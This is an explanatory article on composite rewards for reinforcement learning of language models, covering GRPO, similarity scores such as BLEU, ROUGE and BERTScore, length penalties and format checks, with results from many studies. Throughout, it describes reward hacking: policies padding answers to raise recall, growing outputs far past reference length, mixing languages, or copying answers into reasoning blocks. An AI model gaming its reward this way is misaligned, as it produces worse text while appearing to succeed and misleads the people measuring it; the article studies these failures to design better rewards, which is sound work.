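# Combining similarity scores with length, format and verifiable checks in rewards for language models

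## What is a composite reward, and what is each part meant to prevent?

A composite reward is a single training signal that a program computes from several scores. Engineers use composite rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, mostly when the model has to write more than a short answer, such as a summary, a story or a line of dialogue. One score usually measures how closely the text resembles an existing good answer. The others cover its length, its layout, or simple rules such as a ban on repetition. Designers add these because a model can raise its resemblance score without writing any better. It is still an open question whether the added scores prevent this or only lead the model to raise whichever score is easiest instead.

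### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over the texts it could produce in reply to a prompt. In each training step, the policy samples some outputs, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because only the scoring program evaluates the text, a quality it does not measure has no direct effect on the update.

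Many recent designs run this loop with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems and that Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe as widely adopted. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G outputs (64 in the original work), scores them all, and converts each reward rᵢ into an *advantage*:

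```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)
```

Suppose four outputs earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update pushes the model toward the last output and away from the first, with no push in either direction for the middle two. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output receives the same advantage, so if a story earns its 0.6 because of one padded paragraph, the update reinforces the padding along with everything else in the story.

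The subtraction cancels any score that is the same for every output in the group, so the policy learns nothing from it. Because of the division, rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 produce exactly the same four advantages as the rewards above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this effect for tasks with right and wrong answers, where questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right have a low standard deviation and so receive large advantages. It mentions a proposal to drop the division. This would remove the bias but also give less weight to hard questions with only a few correct outputs, which may be the ones worth learning from.

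### Why long texts invite similarity scores

A *verifiable check* is a test that a program can decide by rule. For a mathematics problem with an answer key, a program can compare the final answer with the key and return 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines its reward this way.

There is no answer key for a short story or an explanation of how a fridge works. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models on three collections of questions and instructions with answers averaging 185 words. Such answers need to be coherent, concise and informative, and these qualities are hard to turn into discrete rules. Two good answers may have almost no sentences in common. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *BLEUBERI*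 that many instructions, including those for creative writing, have no single correct response.

A designer often has a *reference*, an answer good enough to imitate, written by a person or a strong model. Comparing outputs with it also takes little compute. Chang and colleagues found the word-overlap score BLEU to be up to 48 times faster than a *reward model* with eight billion parameters, a network trained on human preferences to grade answers. Speed matters because GRPO needs a score for every output in every group.

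### The similarity scores

A *similarity score* measures how closely an output matches the reference. The oldest kind counts shared words. *Precision* is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses the reference *people like foreign cars*, which is short enough to score by hand. The first two candidate outputs in the table come from that paper, and the other two are variations on the second.

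| Candidate | Words | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consumers prefer imported cars | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| people like visiting places abroad | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| people like visiting places abroad in foreign cars | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| people like | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The candidate with the right meaning scores lowest. *People like visiting places abroad* beats it because of two accidental matches, and Zhang and colleagues note that the established scores BLEU and METEOR also rank this pair the wrong way round. Adding three words to the travel sentence gives it perfect recall, though it is still about travel, and cutting it to its first two words gives it perfect precision.

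BLEU, the standard score in machine translation, builds on precision. It extends the count from single words to *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words, usually up to n = 4. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so writing *cars* ten times earns credit for one. The formula combines the precisions pₙ, with weights wₙ, and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty BP:

```
BLEU = BP · exp( Σ wₙ log pₙ )
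BP   = 1 if c > r, otherwise exp(1 − r/c)
```

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. For *people like*, c is 2 and r is 4, so the penalty cuts the score to 37% of what precision alone would give. In this sense BLEU is already a small composite. It combines a similarity term with a length term, which is included because precision favours outputs that stop early.

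ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, is based mainly on recall. ROUGE-1 measures the recall of single words, and ROUGE-2 measures the recall of word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps. The eight-word travel sentence also gets a perfect ROUGE-L recall score, since *people*, *like*, *foreign* and *cars* appear in it in that order. Extra words never lower recall. Software often reports F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 penalizes padding, but the eight-word sentence still scores 0.67 and the five-word one 0.44. METEOR also compares single words, but it accepts stems, synonyms and paraphrases, so *running* can match *run*.

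Zhang and colleagues proposed BERTScore as the remedy, replacing exact matching with a measure of similarity between tokens. A pretrained language model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

```
Recall    = average, over reference tokens, of the best cosine with any output token
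Precision = average, over output tokens, of the best cosine with any reference token
F1        = 2 · Precision · Recall / (Precision + Recall)
```

The word *imported* can now earn credit for matching *foreign*. In practice, the scores fall in a much narrower range than the possible −1 to 1, so Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them against the average score of random sentence pairs.

A coarser method gives each text one embedding. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) fine-tune a model so that texts with similar meanings have nearby embeddings. By default, each embedding is the average of the text's token vectors. The score is the cosine between the two embeddings, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). This method cut the search for the closest pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours to about five seconds. But one vector has to represent everything about a text. On arguments about topics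 absent from the training data, the method's rank correlation was about seven points lower than that of a model that reads both texts together.

Trained scorers read the output and the reference together and learn to predict human ratings directly. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, did this by fitting a layer on top of the language model BERT. Ratings are scarce, so they first trained the scorer on about 6.5 million artificial pairs, made by dropping words from Wikipedia sentences, filling in blanks, or translating into another language and back. On ratings of translations from 2017, BLEURT's average rank correlation with people was 0.625, against 0.580 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU. Those translation systems predate BLEURT, so none had been trained to score well on it, as a model would be if BLEURT were its reward. Li and colleagues trained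 a similar scorer for paragraph-length answers, PrefBERT, on about 19,000 rated examples and used it as a reward.

### Reward hacking

The eight-word travel sentence is a small example of *reward hacking*, or gaming, which means raising the reward in ways that do not improve, or that damage, what the designer wanted. This can happen without any intent to cheat. If padded outputs happen to score above their group's average, GRPO makes padding more likely, the next groups contain more of it, and the longest of those outputs may again score above average. Experiments with a similarity score as the only reward have produced results ranging from real improvement to visibly worse text.

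### The general formula

Most composite rewards are variations on one sum:

```
R = w_sim · S(output, reference) + w_fmt · F(output) + w_chk · C(prompt, output)
    − w_len · L(output, reference)
```

S is the similarity score. F is a *format validator*, which tests the structure of the output and not its content. C stands for further verifiable checks, L for a penalty that grows as the length leaves an acceptable range, and each w is a weight. GRPO turns R into advantages, and the training objective then subtracts one more quantity:

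```
objective = (expected gain, computed from the advantages) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)
```

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from that of the model before training, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. An older practice subtracts this penalty from the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* moved it into the objective, with β set to 0.04, to keep it out of the advantage calculation.

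The similarity term stops the policy from earning the rest of the reward with well-formatted text that is unrelated to the task. It is usually also the main objective, but it can serve only as a safeguard. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), for example, the policy rewrites sentences to make them harder to translate. A rewrite loses half a point if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original sentence's is below 0.70, and gains half a point otherwise.

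Length penalties discourage padding, and two-sided versions also discourage cutting the text short. The translation project needs a length term because a model can easily make a sentence difficult by making it long-winded. *Read Before You Use* (2026), which trains a vision-language model to answer questions, lets an answer run to twice the length of the reference without penalty, then applies a penalty that rises steadily to a maximum of 0.5. In exploratory runs for *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026), one model failed to end its outputs and kept writing to the maximum length, so the final reward shrinks exponentially once an output exceeds the reference by more than five words.

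A format validator stops outputs from earning credit for their content when they lack the structure the application needs. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) requires three labelled blocks: what the model sees in a film clip, its reasoning, and the line the character speaks. If a block is missing or empty, every reward term that depends on it scores zero.

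The remaining checks catch kinds of degenerate text that the designer can foresee. *POLARIS* (2026), a project on long stories, penalises self-repetition and, separately, any output with fewer than 150 words or almost no visible characters. The Catalan project deducts 0.5 when the output copies the source sentence unchanged and the reference does not, which is sensible because a sentence tends to share many words with its simplified version. Neither project uses a plain sum, since the Catalan one multiplies by its length factor and *POLARIS* adds a gate.

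The KL penalty discourages any large departure from the starting model, rather than targeting a particular exploit. The rationale is that text with an undeserved score is often text the starting model would hardly ever have produced. It is unclear how strong the penalty needs to be. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) got slightly better results with a very weak penalty (β = 0.0005) than with none. The rest of its reward is typical for stories, a weighted sum of stylistic similarity, narrative quality, and a check that the story has the right length and ends with the words "THE END".

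Wang and colleagues combine nearly all of these parts. Their reward is a weighted sum of format (1.0), the BERTScore F1 between the generated line and the true one (1.0), the match between the described scene and the video frames (0.8), and the usefulness of the reasoning (0.8). The objective also includes a KL penalty. The reasoning term measures how much the model's observations and reasoning raise the probability that a frozen model assigns to the true line. The model could easily raise that probability by drafting the line inside the reasoning block, so before scoring they delete reasoning sentences that copy the answer, and then they subtract a further penalty for copying.

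## How well does a similarity score work as the only reward?

Experiments that train on a similarity score alone have reached opposite results. With BLEU as the only reward, a seven-billion-parameter model nearly matched a copy trained on a learned reward model. A smaller model trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore was rated worse after training than before. This difference matters for composite rewards because the extra terms have much more to correct when the similarity score alone makes the model worse.

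### The exploit each score invites

Suppose a policy has finished a passable answer and could add one more word. The word has some probability p of matching a word in the reference that the answer has not matched yet. Whether adding it raises the expected score depends on the formula:

```
Recall rises     if p > 0
Precision rises  if p > Precision
F1 rises         if p > F1 / 2
```

The last line follows from writing F1 as 2M / (c + r), where M is the number of matches, c is the output length and r is the reference length. The extra word adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator.

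Rewarding recall encourages padding, and rewarding precision encourages stopping early. F1 balances the two but still rewards some padding. At an F1 of 0.3, for example, adding any word with more than a 15% chance of matching the reference raises the expected score.

When an output is shorter than the reference, adding even a useless word raises its BLEU score, because the brevity penalty shrinks faster than precision falls. For example, if BLEU counts only single words, *people like* scores 0.37 against the reference *people like foreign cars*, and *people like purple Tuesdays* scores 0.50. Once the output is as long as the reference, the brevity penalty no longer applies, and another word raises the score only if it raises precision. BLEU therefore pushes outputs toward the reference's length, which limits both padding and truncation but makes the choice of reference important.

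*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a recall reward can fail badly. The paper's reward averages a content term with a set of style checks. The content term compares the keywords in the output with those in the reference, in order, and divides by the length of the longer keyword list, so adding extra keywords can lower the score. When the researchers replaced this term with the share of reference keywords present in the output, the policy wrote very long answers to include more of them. The average benchmark score fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 achieved with no content term. The style checks, which can include answer length, did not prevent this, although they made up half of the reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that write critiques, which produce far too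 many when rewarded for recall.

Embedding scores have a different weakness, which is that a wrong text can score highly if it is on topic. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have similar embeddings although one can't replace the other. Word-level F1 worked better than embeddings for that project's task of comparing two instructions. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes an embedding model fine-tuned to be sensitive to facts. Even with that model, a heavy overlap in names and topic words can outweigh an error in how the named things relate, such as swapping the buyer and the seller in a takeover.

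Contextual embeddings also remain sensitive to which words a text uses. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compares real summaries with distractors that contain many matching words but don't summarize anything. BERTScore failed on 64% of the examples, while BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, failed on 20%.

Rescaling a similarity score does not fix cases where a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) proposes a reward based on the cosine similarity between the policy's output and a stronger model's output, raised to a power α to emphasize the highest similarities. This changes the gaps between scores but not their order, so the wrong answer still scores higher.

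A trained scorer can be unreliable on kinds of text that were rare in its training data, and it is hard to know in advance which kinds those are. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) trained a policy to write Thai titles for Chinese texts. The reward came from a reranker, a model trained to score relevance, and the only added check was that the output was in Thai. The outputs grew to an average of 866.6 characters, while the reference titles averaged 162.1.

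### Early BLEU and ROUGE rewards

Researchers used these scores as rewards well before large language models. *TensorBLEU* (2025) traces the practice to work by Ranzato and colleagues in 2015, which used REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, to optimize metrics such as BLEU directly. They wanted to address exposure bias, which arises because a model is ordinarily trained to continue correct text but in use has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Others applied the idea to dialogue, and to summaries with ROUGE as the reward. Chang and colleagues identify noisy gradient estimates, unstable training and degraded output as the recurring problems. They attribute their own better results to stronger starting models, better references and newer algorithms.

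### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked how often BLEU matches people's preferences. They used 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots, excluding ties, and scored each answer against references written by other language models. With five references, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the user's choice 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time. Reward models with eight and 27 billion parameters reached 76.7% and 77.6%, though the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one. BLEU comes close to the reward models on either figure, but the length rule alone covers more than half the gap between chance (50%) and BLEU.

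The quality of the references strongly affected agreement. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than the length rule. A reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, gave only 69.5%. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, and the researchers suspect that the many unmatched n-grams obscured the useful ones.

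The average of the standardized BLEU and reward-model scores matched people's judgments more often than either score alone, which suggests that the two measure partly different qualities.

The agreement does not hold for every task. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look quite different. For summaries written by language models, *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found that BLEU and ROUGE correlated weakly or negatively with human judgments on most datasets. ROUGE-1 did track human ratings well on patents, since exact terminology matters there.

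Chang and colleagues assembled 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's output had the lowest BLEU. They ran GRPO with BLEU as the reward for one pass over these prompts, with eight outputs per prompt, then repeated the run with the smaller reward model. GPT-4.1-mini graded the results on four instruction-following benchmarks.

| Average benchmark score | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
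|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, same number of updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Random rewards brought no meaningful gain on the Qwen models, so BLEU was supplying real information. The last two rows compare the BLEU reward with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to reproduce the references token by token. On these benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning with the same references and as many updates as GRPO matched or beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and did equally well on Llama.

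The outputs showed few signs of gaming. Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared 120 anonymized pairs from the 7B models. One judged the output of the BLEU-trained model at least as good as that of the model trained with the reward model in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. Ties count in BLEU's favor, so the second co-author could have slightly preferred the reward model's outputs. The two agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both chose a winner). In an automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU-trained model did better on two of three question sets and was level with the other model on the third.

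The BLEU-trained 3B model opened 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although the word appears in fewer than 1% of the references, so BLEU is very unlikely to have rewarded it. The models trained with a reward model developed a similar habit with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency already present from pretraining.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) independently tested the released models on four chat and creative-writing benchmarks. The BLEU-trained Llama averaged 11.6, against 24.0 for a Llama that learned from a reward model and planned its answers before writing them. The BLEU-trained Qwen scored slightly higher than its counterpart on one benchmark (12.8 to 10.8) and much lower on another (−6.5 to 22.2). These gaps cannot be attributed to BLEU alone, because the prompts, the reward model and the planning step all differed.

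### ROUGE-L and BERTScore on models that already follow instructions

The study by Li and colleagues, who include *BLEUBERI*'s first author, Yapei Chang, reports much less favorable results. The researchers trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 29,500 prompts, with four outputs per prompt and a separate run for each reward. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated the 3B models' answers to a sample of 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer.

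| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 rating | 3B, GPT-4 rating | 3B, human rating | 3B, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

The share of the 1.5B model's answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or 5 fell from 38.9% to 8.8% with ROUGE-L as the reward and to 6.5% with BERTScore. The 3B model's decline was small, and the human raters saw none. They did not rate the 1.5B models, so the worst result in the study is based only on GPT-4's ratings.

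The 3B model gave generic answers under both similarity rewards, but it didn't game either one dramatically. Under ROUGE-L its answers were also repetitive, with repeats making up 8.6% of word pairs, up from 4.7%. When asked to categorize three AI technologies, the models trained on each reward only defined them. Over training, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak to learn much from. This is plausible for ROUGE-L but less clear for BERTScore, because its scores fall in a narrow range in practice and a rise of 0.25 can be large.

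PrefBERT, the small scorer that the researchers trained on human ratings, compared outputs with the same references and improved both models. But it does not reliably guard against false statements. In one example, the PrefBERT-trained model was asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is and described the founder of an online furniture company. The reference answer, from a much larger Qwen model, describes a film actor, as does the untrained 3B model's answer. The larger model may be wrong too, but the paper presents the furniture answer as a success in following instructions.

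### What could explain the difference

Experiments have directly varied two of the likely causes, the references and the choice of prompts. Some evidence suggests that the starting model matters too, but it comes from comparisons in which other things also differed.

Chang and colleagues used *base models*, which have been through pretraining but little or no training in answering requests. They first gave Llama a short round of supervised fine-tuning. A base model may not answer at all. One Qwen model, asked for headlines about bio-energy, produced a programming exercise mixed with Korean. For such a model, resembling any competent answer is a big improvement. A model that already answers sensibly has less to gain from being compared with a reference answer, and more of the remaining differences are in wording.

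Jiang and colleagues trained models with BLEU as the reward, as a baseline for their own method, using 10,000 prompts with references from GPT-4o-mini. This raised the average score of the Qwen2.5-7B base model from 11.6 to 31.6, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, from 40.9 to 39.4. The Llama model's largest loss was on IFEval, a test of explicit constraints that a program can check, where accuracy fell from 76.8% to 69.2%. It improved on Arena-Hard, which is more open-ended. These results fit the idea that similarity rewards help base models most, but the two models come from different families. Training the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model with BLEU would be a cleaner test.

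Bad references cannot explain the Llama result, because supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 prompts raised that model's average to 43.1. But bad references may well explain much of what Li and colleagues saw. Some of their references were casual Reddit answers, which the paper describes as often low in quality or factually wrong, and fine-tuning on the full set did at least as much harm as the similarity rewards. Under the BERTScore reward, the 1.5B model's rating also fell more on the Reddit questions (1.27 points) than on instructions whose references came from an older OpenAI model (0.39 points). PrefBERT's success with the same references suggests that poor references do most harm when the score compares the texts closely.

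Chang and colleagues tested the effect of references directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 hard prompts with several sets of references. The average score was 45.3 with the dataset's original references, 42.4 with Claude's and 34.6 with Gemini's, which was almost the same as before training. Length is a likely cause of Gemini's low score. Its references averaged about 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512, so the brevity penalty would often have applied however good the answer was.

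Prompt selection mattered just as much. With the original references, training on 1,000 hard prompts gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts, 38.8 for medium ones and 33.4 for easy ones, which is slightly below the untrained model's 34.3. Outputs for easy prompts already resemble the reference, so the score differences within a group may come mostly from chance differences in wording, which GRPO's normalization then magnifies. Neither Li and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues selected for difficulty, but the base models Jiang and colleagues trained still improved.

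The choice of metric seems less important. In the setup of Chang and colleagues, training with a BERTScore reward and five references gave 44.2, the same as BLEU with five references. Averaging BLEU with the reward model gave 43.9, lower than BLEU alone on the same prompts, even though this combination had agreed best with human votes on existing answers. The differences between these individual runs are small.

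There is only limited evidence on how the length of training affects results. When the number of hard prompts rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the score of the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B stayed roughly the same (45.3 and 44.6), while that of the model trained on the reward model rose from 44.1 to 45.9. Li and colleagues used about six times as many prompts as the larger run, but they did not track independent ratings during training, so it is unknown whether their models improved before they declined.

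Output limits also differed, at 512 tokens in *BLEUBERI* and 1,024 in the PrefBERT study. Neither study varied the limit on its own. One *BLEUBERI* run raised it to 1,024, and the average score fell from 45.3 to 38.6, but that run also made the model reason before answering and used a smaller batch. The limit probably had little effect on the 3B models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, whose answers averaged about 180 words.

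Automatic judges that favor long answers clearly distort some of these comparisons. GPT-4 gave the 3B model trained with a reward model the highest rating of any 3B model, 3.99, while human raters gave its 710-word answers 2.55. The ROUGE-L and BERTScore models' answers were only slightly shorter than the starting model's, so this bias would explain little of their decline. In *BLEUBERI*, it could favor BLEU training on Qwen2.5-7B, where the BLEU-trained model gave longer answers than the model trained with a reward model (686 tokens against 554), and reward-model training on Llama, where the BLEU-trained model's answers were shorter (578 against 764).

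### Similarity rewards on narrower tasks

On tasks with a more definite answer, similarity rewards often improve the chosen score more than they improve anything else. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compares BLEU, three versions of ROUGE, and METEOR as rewards for answering questions about speech. Each reward produced the best result on its own metric but usually hurt the others. BLEU had the best average score, but a policy that was writing better answers should have improved on most of the metrics at once.

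*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that, in translation between Tibetan and Chinese, a reward based only on embedding similarity often led to outputs that mixed the two languages. If an embedding places equivalent Tibetan and Chinese phrases close together, mixing the languages barely lowers the reward. Adding a check on the output language gave the best results, and adding BLEU made them worse. However, success was measured by semantic similarity, which favors a reward built from embeddings.

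*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) has a more independent measure. It trains a model to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations. One experiment trained the model to prefer reconstructions with high BERTScores over those with low ones, using direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs instead of sampling new outputs. BERTScore barely changed, and separate scores for how well the reconstructions preserved the gist and the details of the original fell slightly. Training on either of those two scores instead improved both substantially but lowered BERTScore.

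## How do length terms work, and what do they miss?

A length term lowers the reward of an output that is longer or shorter than the designer wants. Most length terms compare the output's length with the reference's, while others use a fixed token limit. They can stop a policy from writing overly long outputs, as they did in experiments on simplifying sentences and naming emotions. But a length term measures only length, so a policy can satisfy it with text that is no better or that leaves out something useful.

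### Penalties relative to the reference

The oldest design is BLEU's brevity penalty, which multiplies the score by exp(1 − r/c) when the output length c is shorter than the reference length r. An output at 90% of the reference length still keeps 89% of its score. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, writes that the penalty "acts like a cheating detector" for translations that stop early. BLEU needs no penalty for long outputs because precision already penalizes them, but a reward based on recall does need one.

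A two-sided design comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. They trained a model to write the next message that a particular person would send in a chat or on Reddit. The main reward comes from a language model that judges which of two replies, the generated one or the real one, a human wrote. The length penalty leaves a tolerance band around the real reply's length. With ρ as the generated length divided by the real length, it is:

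```
short   = max((ρ_min − ρ) / ρ_min, 0)
long    = max((ρ − ρ_max) / ρ_max, 0)
penalty = min(w_short · short + w_long · long, cap)
```

For Reddit, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.1, the weights are 0.45 for short replies and 0.15 for long ones, and the cap is 0.25. For chat, the band runs from 0.6 to 1.4, the weights are 0.40 and 0.20, and the cap is 0.40. The researchers chose these values by looking at what the model wrote before reinforcement learning. The heavier weight on short replies is less lopsided than it looks, because a reply can be several times too long but never more than 100% too short.

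These penalties are mild. A Reddit reply 2.2 times as long as the real one loses 0.15, while each point on the judge's seven-point scale adds 0.17 (up to a ceiling of five points). If the extra length raised the judge's score by one point, the longer reply would earn a slightly higher reward overall.

The same project shows why a similarity reward in particular needs a length term. Without any training on this task, GPT-5 scored high on similarity to the real Reddit replies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its verbose replies, which happened to cover more of the key points but also read less like a person's. The language model that scored similarity was instructed to mark down extraneous content, but this apparently didn't offset the advantage of verbosity.

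*Read Before You Use*, the project on answering questions from visual memory, penalizes only long answers. With L words in the answer and G in the reference, the deduction is:

```
penalty = 0.5 · min(1, max(0, L − 2G) / 2G)
```

The length penalty reaches its maximum, 0.5 on a correctness score that runs from 0 to 1, when an answer is four times as long as the reference. Tying the limit to the reference suits a dataset whose answers vary in length, but it is strict when the reference is very short. If the reference is "yes", a three-word answer loses 0.25 and a four-word answer loses 0.5.

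The penalty is capped, so it stops growing once an output exceeds four times the reference length. If every output in a GRPO group is that long, they all lose the same 0.5 and the penalty cancels out of the advantages, so it would not train a policy that already writes far too much to write less. Even below the cap, the penalty would be too weak for some similarity scores. Each extra word lowers the reward by 1/(4G), while under single-word recall a new match adds 1/G, so padding would still raise the expected reward whenever a word had more than a 25% chance of matching. *Read Before You Use* avoids this problem by using a language model to grade correctness, with a rubric that also marks down filler.

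The Catalan simplification project multiplies the reward by a factor instead of subtracting a penalty:

```
factor = 1                                   if excess ≤ 5 words
factor = exp(−4 · excess / reference length) if excess > 5 words
```

The excess is the output's length minus the reference's. Once the excess passes five words, the formula counts all of it, not only the part beyond five, so the reward drops suddenly. With a 20-word reference, a 25-word output keeps its full reward, but a 26-word output keeps 30%.

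The next table applies all these formulas to a 20-word reference. A minus sign marks a deduction and a multiplication sign marks a factor.

| Output length in words | 10 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU brevity penalty | ×0.37 | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 |
| User simulator, Reddit | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| User simulator, chat | −0.07 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
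| Visual memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Catalan simplification | ×1 | ×1 | ×0.14 | ×0.02 | under ×0.001 | under ×0.001 |

The designs differ most in how they treat a 40-word output. It receives no length penalty in the visual-memory project, but in the Catalan project it loses nearly all of its reward, and no gain in similarity could make up for that.

### Penalties relative to a fixed limit

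Long reasoning about a mathematics problem usually has no reference to measure against. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for such problems, therefore ties its penalty to the maximum number of tokens the policy may write:

```
penalty = 0                                     if L ≤ L_max − window
penalty = (L − (L_max − window)) / window       if L_max − window < L ≤ L_max
penalty = 1                                     if L > L_max
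```

With a maximum of 20,480 tokens and a window of 4,096, the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches 0.5 at 18,432. The usual practice was to cut off an output at the maximum and give it a bad reward. *DAPO* warns that this can penalize sound reasoning just for being long, which can confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. The researchers first excluded cut-off outputs from the update, which raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 30% to 36%. Another change brought it to 38%, and the gradual penalty then raised it to 41%. Each change was tested on top of the earlier ones, so the penalty by itself might add more or less than three points.

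*VL Norm* (2025) found no such benefit on CountDown, a number puzzle. Training with the same penalty produced the shortest responses of the methods compared, and the paper concludes that this limited exploration and performance. *FLOORA* (2026), which reuses the formula to train a model that designs floor plans, points out that the penalty gives no reward for being shorter; below the window, length has no effect. Responses probably get shorter anyway because a policy cannot control its length exactly. Whenever some outputs in a group land in the window, GRPO favors the shorter ones beside them, and the whole range of lengths drifts down.

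The effect of a length penalty depends on its size relative to the range of the main reward. *DAPO* gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a gap of 2. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives 1 and 0, and halves the penalty to keep the same balance. Similarity scores for outputs to the same prompt often differ by much less, so a penalty copied unchanged from mathematics could easily outweigh those differences.

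A single limit also treats easy and hard prompts alike. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative called Adaptive Length Penalty, which charges for every token but charges more on prompts the model already answers well:

```
reward = correct − k · length · max(accuracy on this prompt, 1/N)
```

Here *correct* is 1 or 0, k sets the overall strength, and N is the number of outputs in the group. With eight outputs, the penalty per token is eight times as large on a prompt that the policy always gets right as on one that it never gets right. DRPO, another method the paper describes, compares lengths only among correct outputs, so that a correct output keeps a positive learning signal however long it is. Both methods need to know which outputs are correct. A similarity score doesn't separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, so a designer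 who wanted to use either method for stories or summaries would have to invent a cutoff.

### Sentence simplification in Catalan

*Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* describes how SARI, a similarity score, came to favor run-on text. SARI compares an output with both the source sentence and a reference simplification, and grades the words the output keeps, adds and deletes. Suppose the source is *the committee commenced its deliberations* and the reference is *the committee began its talks*. An output that repeated the source and then added *it began its talks* would contain every word it should keep and every word it should add. Its only error under SARI would be failing to delete *commenced* and *deliberations*.

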